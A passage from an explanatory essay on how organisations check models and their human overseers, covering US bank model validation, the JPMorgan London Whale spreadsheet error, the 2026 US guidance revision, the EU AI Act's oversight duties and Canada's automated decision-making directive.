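- Influence: validators have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. A record of models that changed after validation is good evidence of influence.

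These conditions closely match three of the four that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power. The fourth, self-control, has no direct counterpart, although the regulators told banks to give validation enough resources.

Banks therefore still need both technical understanding and domain expertise, but fewer people need to have them. A few validators can pool their knowledge to test a model that scores 100,000 loan applications, so the loan officers who see the scores don't each have to learn statistics.

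The regulators accepted that developers and users might be the best people to do some of the testing, provided someone independent reviewed it critically and did further work. They also regarded the developer as an important but not objective source of information.

### Checking a credit model

Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The steps in this example follow the 2011 guidance, except for rebuilding the model, which is one practical way to do the second step.

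1. Validators review the concept and the data. They ask why the developers chose each variable and whether the borrowers in the data resemble those who will apply. If the data cover only years of low unemployment, a statistician can see which years are missing, and an experienced lender knows which borrowers a recession would hurt most.
2. They rebuild the model from its documentation to see whether they get the same answers, or compare it with a benchmark such as a credit bureau's data. A difference does not prove that the model is wrong, because the benchmark could be, but somebody has to explain it. They also change the inputs slightly. If an extra $100 of income doubles a borrower's estimated risk, the model is unstable.
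3. They compare forecasts with outcomes, using a period that the developers did not use to build the model. This is called back-testing.
4. They recommend limits on use. If the faults are serious, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under tight constraints.
5. They keep monitoring the model and review it at least once a year, because borrowers and the economy change.

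The third step might produce these results for 10,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Range expected from chance | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 36–64 | 54 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 72–108 | 97 |
| High | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 136–184 | 221 |

The model ranks the bands correctly but badly underestimates defaults in the riskiest one. A bank that tested only the ranking would miss the problem. Most of its loan officers would miss it too, because an officer with 40 high-risk loans would expect about three defaults and see four or five.

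The ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so validators would have to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. In the meantime they could stop the use of the model for high-risk loans, or have the bank raise the estimates for that band to about 11 per cent.

Monitoring includes cases where staff overrule the model. The Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to record the reasons for these overrides and track how they turned out. If the overrides consistently prove more accurate than the model, the model probably needs revision. Allegheny County's screeners overrode many wrong scores, and a similar analysis of their decisions might have led the county to find the database fault.

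Banks have to test purchased models too, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Without the code, they can still compare the model's predictions with benchmarks and with their own customers' defaults, much as hospitals can test sepsis software on their own patients.

### The London Whale

Less than ten months after the guidance appeared, the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, switched to a faulty risk model. The office managed the bank's excess cash, and its traders had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. Journalists nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank lost $6.2 billion on these trades, according to a Senate report described by the Los Angeles Times (2013).

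The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the one-day VaR is $100 million at the 95 per cent level, losses should exceed $100 million on only about one day in 20. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case, reports that the office exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days in January 2012. On 30 January it changed to a new VaR model, which immediately appeared to halve the figure. The bank later discovered that it had not implemented the new model properly, and went back to the old one.

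The man who built the new VaR model worked for the traders, not for risk managers, and had never built one before. He described himself as rushed and under a lot of pressure, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. He also ran the model once it was in use, and it depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. Senate investigators found that some of its components were flawed and untested.

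JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the January 2013 report of the bank's own task force. The review showed that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. On 23 January 2012 the modeller's boss, a trader, emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank approved the model a week after that email, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure.

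### Dividing by the wrong number

*Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) reported that a formula error in one spreadsheet lowered the VaR. According to Forensic Legibility, a website that analyses such cases, the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the model's measure of volatility, which is how much prices or rates tend to move.

If a rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent, the increase of one percentage point is 22 per cent of the two rates' average (4.5) but only 11 per cent of their sum (9). The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet would halve every change it measured.

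VaR rises roughly in line with volatility. In a hypothetical portfolio with a correct VaR of $120 million and a limit of $100 million, the faulty formula would show a VaR of about $60 million. The traders would appear to have room under the limit to take more risk when they were already over it.

The new model may have differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole reduction JPMorgan saw. A correct VaR might not have prevented the losses either, because the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the same three months.

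### Which condition failed

The reviewers most clearly lacked influence. They belonged to a separate group and could see that the model depended on manual copying, but they did not stop the bank from using it before anyone had automated and tested it. The task force also found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

The traders had the wrong incentives. The office needed a lower risk figure to stay within its limit, and it was allowed to commission the model that would produce one. The new model halved the VaR, so the traders had no reason to look for a mistake. They would probably have looked that same day if it had doubled the VaR. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* likewise describes an office under pressure to minimise its reported risk.

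The builder lacked competence, but there is less evidence that the reviewers lacked it. Finding the error did not require a rare combination of skills, because anyone who entered 4 and 5 into the formula and worked out the answer by hand would have seen it. The old model was also an obvious benchmark. The two models disagreed by a factor of two about the same portfolio, so at least one was wrong, and the bank could have compared each with the portfolio's actual daily gains and losses before choosing the more convenient one.

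Outside supervisors did no better at first. The Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades or investigate them properly, though it also accused the bank of hiding its losses from regulators. JPMorgan paid $1.02 billion in penalties in September and October 2013, including $300 million to the OCC, according to Dolfing (2024), a consultant who writes about failed projects. The OCC's power to punish the bank afterwards gave other banks a reason to take their validators more seriously.

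JPMorgan's case is one well-documented failure. When a validator finds a bad formula before anyone uses it, the bank has no reason to announce it, so public records can't be used to count the losses that separate validation teams have prevented. The case is better evidence that a separate team can fail under pressure than that such teams are useless.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 three bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

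The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, which it describes as the work of people with suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about changes. It also keeps the three parts of validation: examining the concept behind the model, comparing its outputs with outcomes, and monitoring it.

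The regulators now put less weight on keeping validators separate. They say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly reasonable, since JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved the model. But an outsider can check whether a validator reports to a trader more easily than whether a review was rigorous.

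*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two texts. Regulators dropped details including back-testing of VaR, testing an old and a revised model side by side, checking computer code and analysing overrides. Several of these checks could have exposed JPMorgan's error. Banks can still do all of them, and a good validator would.

Banks may also use a model before validating it, for example when they have an urgent business need, but they should then consider limiting its use or watching it more closely. JPMorgan's traders would presumably have claimed such a need in January 2012.

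The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it rested on statistical theory, but its fault lay in simple arithmetic inside it. Validators who read the exclusion too broadly could skip the arithmetic within a model and miss this kind of error.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many complex models may also need it. Orrick compares this with an earlier threshold of $1 billion, which came from the FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and applied only to banks the FDIC supervised. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no minimum size but said that a small bank with a few moderately complex models could do much less.

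The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, but it still covers other kinds of AI. For example, it applies to a conventional machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default. If a bank uses an LLM to summarise loan applications and recommend a decision, the bank must decide for itself what controls the tool needs.

### Arguments over the change

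Orrick reports that the old guidance led banks to spend heavily on compliance, especially regular validation and documentation, and that supervisors and banks applied it more rigidly than the regulators intended. The problem was worst at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already needed to explain that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. Banks could use the money saved on rechecking harmless models to check the few that might ruin them.

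American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, accepts that regulators designed the 2011 guidance for ordinary statistical models and that banks were unsure how to apply it to LLMs. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. But the article argues that the framework's poor fit doesn't justify removing it without a replacement. It warns particularly about agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and it may be unclear who is accountable.

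The old guidance covered systems with numerical outputs, even when the inputs were matters of judgement. An LLM that gave applicants a credit score would therefore have counted as a model, while one that wrote a paragraph about each applicant might not have. The 2026 exclusion removes that ambiguity, but it also removes the expectation that someone independent should test an LLM's credit scores.

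OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. But a validator can no longer persuade a reluctant executive just by warning that examiners would object to an untested model. The validator has to argue that the model is actually dangerous, which is harder before anything has gone wrong.

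In the same bulletin, the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information soon on how banks manage model risk and use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Banks and critics could use their responses to propose tests for these tools, but the request would not by itself create any duties.

### What other fields would need

Validation works best when somebody learns whether the model was right. A bank knows within a year whether a borrower has missed payments, and can compare a daily VaR with the next day's losses. But banks never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, and a model of 30-year mortgages takes decades to test fully. For such models, the 2011 guidance suggested early warning measures, such as missed payments in the first few months.

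Child-welfare agencies have a harder problem, because an investigation can change the outcome that the tool predicted. There may be no agreed outcome for a humanities grant. Independent reviewers in these fields could still check the data and the code, and would have noticed that DOGE's script truncated the text of contracts. But they could not produce evidence as persuasive as a count of 221 defaults when the model predicted 160.

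Bank validators have also been backed by supervisors who could fine the bank. The 2011 text was issued as guidance, but Congress's audit office concluded that it was legally a rule, according to American Banker. An AI company could quickly copy the banks' organisational structure, but its validators would have only as much influence as its executives chose to give them.

A second team of experts is expensive, and it costs a small organisation almost as much as a large one. Suppose it costs $1 million a year. A bank with $10 billion in loans recovers that if better models reduce its annual losses by 0.01 per cent of its lending. A bank with $100 million in loans would need a reduction of 1 per cent, which might be more than its total losses in a normal year. This is a good reason to ask less of small banks, but not necessarily to draw the line at $30 billion, because on these invented figures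 a bank with $10 billion in loans could easily justify the team.

Smaller organisations can hire outside validators. The Federal Reserve and the OCC allowed this but wanted someone inside the bank who could understand the results and make sure the bank acted on them. They noted that outsiders need time to learn a bank's data and systems. Public agencies that use similar tools could share a validation team, and would save the most if they also recorded the same outcomes in the same way.

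## Legal duties to appoint competent overseers

Bank supervisors in the US issued their advice on checking models as guidance, but the European Union has made competent oversight a legal duty for anyone who uses AI in certain sensitive decisions. Its 2024 AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is, for instance, to score people's credit, rank job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The Act sets separate duties for the organisation that supplies the system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

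### How the Act divides the knowledge

Article 14 is about design. The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it, with a button or a similar procedure

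Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The provider therefore has most of the technical understanding at first, and the deployer has to find people with domain expertise. But the Act does not define competence. A bank could appoint a data scientist with no lending experience, or a loan officer who has never worked with a model, and argue that either was competent.

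The two articles cover some of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Authority and a stop button give the overseer causal power, and training helps with epistemic access, but neither article addresses whether the overseer wants to find errors. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not protect them much, since flawed advice lowered the Lahore doctors' scores even after a course on AI.

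### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank on the Spanish coast. The company trained the model on people with monthly salaries, and the model treats gaps in income as a sign of credit risk. Many of the bank's customers work in hotels from April to October, earn nothing in winter and repay their loans reliably. The company's engineers know how the model treats income gaps, and the bank's lenders know that hotel workers repay despite having them. Unless somebody connects the two facts, the bank will turn away good customers.

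The Act tries to make this happen through paperwork and reporting. Under Article 13, the company must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The bank must follow the instructions, make sure its own data suit the system's purpose, monitor the results and report risks back to the company. Before using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and describe its plans for human oversight. This can go wrong at any stage:

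| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The company learns that irregular income lowers scores | It never tested the model on seasonal workers |
| The instructions tell the bank | The warning is on page 140, and only the purchasing department has the file |
| Loan officers learn about the problem and may overrule the score | Their manager questions every override |
| The bank notices a pattern | Each officer sees three odd scores a month and mentions them to nobody |
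| The bank tells the company | The company has 50 other customers and calls it a local problem |

If the company never tested the model on seasonal workers, it can write complete and honest instructions that still leave out the fault. The bank would then have to find the fault itself, through the kind of validation that American banks do.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected examples of failures inside deploying organisations. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists false assumptions about overseers, including that they know what to do, have the authority to do it and want to do it well. In Poland, for instance, public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much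 work, too little training and no clear rules about when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The EDPS also describes experiments on lending and hiring that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with every qualification that Article 26 requires might therefore still turn away hotel workers if the bank rewards staff for avoiding defaults and nobody counts the creditworthy applicants they refuse.

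### When the bank becomes the provider

A bank takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary AI tool into a credit scorer. It then needs much of the original builder's knowledge.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, partly deals with this by requiring the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. But the original provider has neither duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a bank used a chatbot to score loan applicants even though the vendor's terms forbid it, for example, the bank would take on a provider's duties but have no right under this rule to the vendor's information or technical access.

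### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

That amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, and the delay to the high-risk duties as its most consequential change. For uses such as credit scoring, hiring and benefits, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 13, 14 and 26.

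The delay will last longer for some systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. A bank could therefore buy a system in 2029 that was not designed for human oversight.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Union said it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened small firms.

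Article 26 of the AI Act will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. Until then, a bank that gives its loan officers a short course has probably met the Act's requirements on staff knowledge, whether or not they learned anything. Other laws, such as those on banking and data protection, may require more.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are probably the main uses of the technology, so the exception could cover many of the cases the rule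 was meant for.

How much a second person helps depends on what they know and whether they look for themselves. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches. Anyone with ordinary training could recognise 70 of them, but the other 30 are close lookalikes that only a specialist in comparing faces could reject. Assume, as in the benefits-office example, that people notice 60 per cent of the errors they are able to recognise.

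| Who checks | False matches caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One person with ordinary training | 42 |
| Two, but the second trusts the first | 42 |
| Two with the same training, each looking separately | 59 |
| One with ordinary training and one specialist, each looking separately | 77 |

A second person with the same knowledge catches some of what the first missed through inattention, but however many such people an organisation adds, they will never catch more than 70. The figure of 59 also depends on their lapses being unrelated. Two officers who look at the same blurred picture and the same high match score will tend to make the same mistake, so the London police who accepted too many facial recognition matches might have done little better in pairs.

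According to the EDPS, one person can review the other's decision, which suits cases where there is time to reflect, or both can decide without knowing what the other thinks. The second arrangement keeps the first person's judgement from influencing the other's, so it is closer to the 59 in the table. But if both must confirm a match and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent of them.

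### Canada's questionnaire and outside reviewers

Canada's federal government puts more of the work before launch. Its Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is managed, has had rules since 2019 for software that makes or supports decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its version of April 2023, requires a department to:

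1. Fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that puts the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (I) to very high impact (IV).
2. From level II upwards, consult at least one qualified expert, who may be a civil servant, an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. Level IV needs at least two. The department must publish the review, or a summary, before launch.
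3. Train staff to review, explain and oversee the system, with more training at higher levels. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.
4. Get approval from the department's most senior official at level III, and from the Treasury Board itself at level IV.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A system's impact level still determines what kind of review it gets and how involved people must be.

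An outside reviewer can find faults that neither the builder nor a caseworker would notice, because the reviewer can examine the whole design and doesn't have to decide a case every few minutes. In the banks' terms, though, the reviewer has competence but little influence. The department must consult an expert and publish the findings, but it can proceed without the expert's consent. It may also choose and pay the reviewer, who may then have an incentive to please the department in order to be hired again.

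The questionnaire itself can understate a system's risk when officials don't know the answers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and a score above 50 per cent puts a system at level III. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for the 41 questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for the risk questions it makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it. For example, a system that scores 90 points (53 per cent) belongs at level III. If nobody knows the answers to questions worth six of those points, the score falls to 84 (just under 50 per cent) and the system drops to level II, where the 2023 text allows it to make decisions without a person.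 The Secretariat advises departments to fill in the form with a team that covers all the relevant fields, which should reduce the number of unknown answers.

### Whether Canadian departments comply

Departments have at least used the questionnaire to assess systems, among them the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the federal police (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

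The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed peer review and publication timing as challenges. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the 2023 amendments then required departments to publish both the assessment and the reviewer's findings before launch, presumably because some had been publishing late or not at all.

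The rate of compliance is hard to establish because the published assessments don't show which ones are missing, though somebody could compare them with Canada's public register of the government's AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical study of that register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries them out. An office within the Treasury Board's own secretariat checks compliance, so the government is largely supervising itself. Older systems have also had a long time to comply. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, gives their deadline as 24 June 2026.

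### Green's proposal

Canada's directive still relies on staff to oversee the tool once it is running, but does not explicitly require testing whether they can. Green would make that test a condition of using the tool. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the tool.

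The evidence in the first stage has to include cases where the right answer is known, as records of how often staff agree with a tool are not enough. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean that the system was nearly always right or that the officers were accepting its recommendations without thinking.

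A benefits agency could do better by planting errors, as the Lahore researchers did. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and record what they miss. About 100 planted errors would give the agency a rough estimate of the share its staff catch. It should hide them among about 2,000 cases so that staff don't come to expect them. At five minutes a case, that is roughly 170 hours of work, or one long day for each of 20 caseworkers. The agency should also have some staff decide the same cases without the tool, to find out whether people do any better with it.

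Public approval instead addresses whether the agency should be asking the question at all. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, even accurate answers to "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" would still have led to cuts to grants that a court later restored, so skill in checking ChatGPT's output would not have prevented those cuts. A public hearing might have prevented them, although a government that wanted the cuts might also have won the vote.

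### Cost, delay and scarce reviewers

The Omnibus gives critics of such schemes some evidence. The EU passed its duties in 2024 and postponed them two years later because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance cost more than expected. A requirement to run experiments and hold public hearings would be an even greater burden, especially for small agencies.

Reviewers are scarce too. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that its AI Office needs enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. If every town that buys a fraud detector needs its own expert review, the same few people will do all the reviews, probably in a hurry. Towns that buy the same product could share a review of the software, but each would still have to test its own staff.

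The objection that review causes delay is more complicated. If a tool would prevent ten wrong refusals of benefits a month, a six-month review would leave 60 people wrongly refused, but if the tool would cause ten a month, the review would prevent 60 wrong refusals. Nobody knows which is true until somebody tests the tool, so the possible harm from delay is a reason to test it quickly but a poor reason to skip the test.

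It also seems unfair to require proof that the algorithm performs well but not that the officials it would assist do, since they make mistakes too. A rule that blocks every unproven tool could keep a worse system in place that nobody has measured. Testing staff with and without the tool would help because it measures how they perform in both cases, but an agency that never proposes a tool would never run the test.

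### Who takes the blame

The main reply to these objections is that an untested overseer also harms other people. Green argues that oversight policies create a false sense of security about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. An agency might examine a tool's error rate closely if it had to run the tool without a supervisor, but with one in place it can put off fixing errors because it assumes the supervisor will catch them.

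When something goes wrong, the overseer is the obvious person to blame. The EDPS compares this with aviation, where a finding of "pilot error" can hide bad training, a confusing cockpit or pressure from the airline. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was reportedly watching television on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was watching. Her job was to stay ready for a rare emergency in a car that drove itself, which is close to the kind of work that Sterz and colleagues think no normal person can stay focused on.

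The AI Act puts its duties on organisations, so a regulator would act against the bank or the software company, not the loan officer. The bank could still discipline the officer for missing a wrong score, or tell a refused customer that a trained member of staff reviewed the case. Both would be harder to defend if the bank had tested before launch how many wrong scores its officers caught. If it knew they caught 60 of every 100, it chose to accept the other 40, and could hardly claim later that the officer on duty should have spotted one of them.
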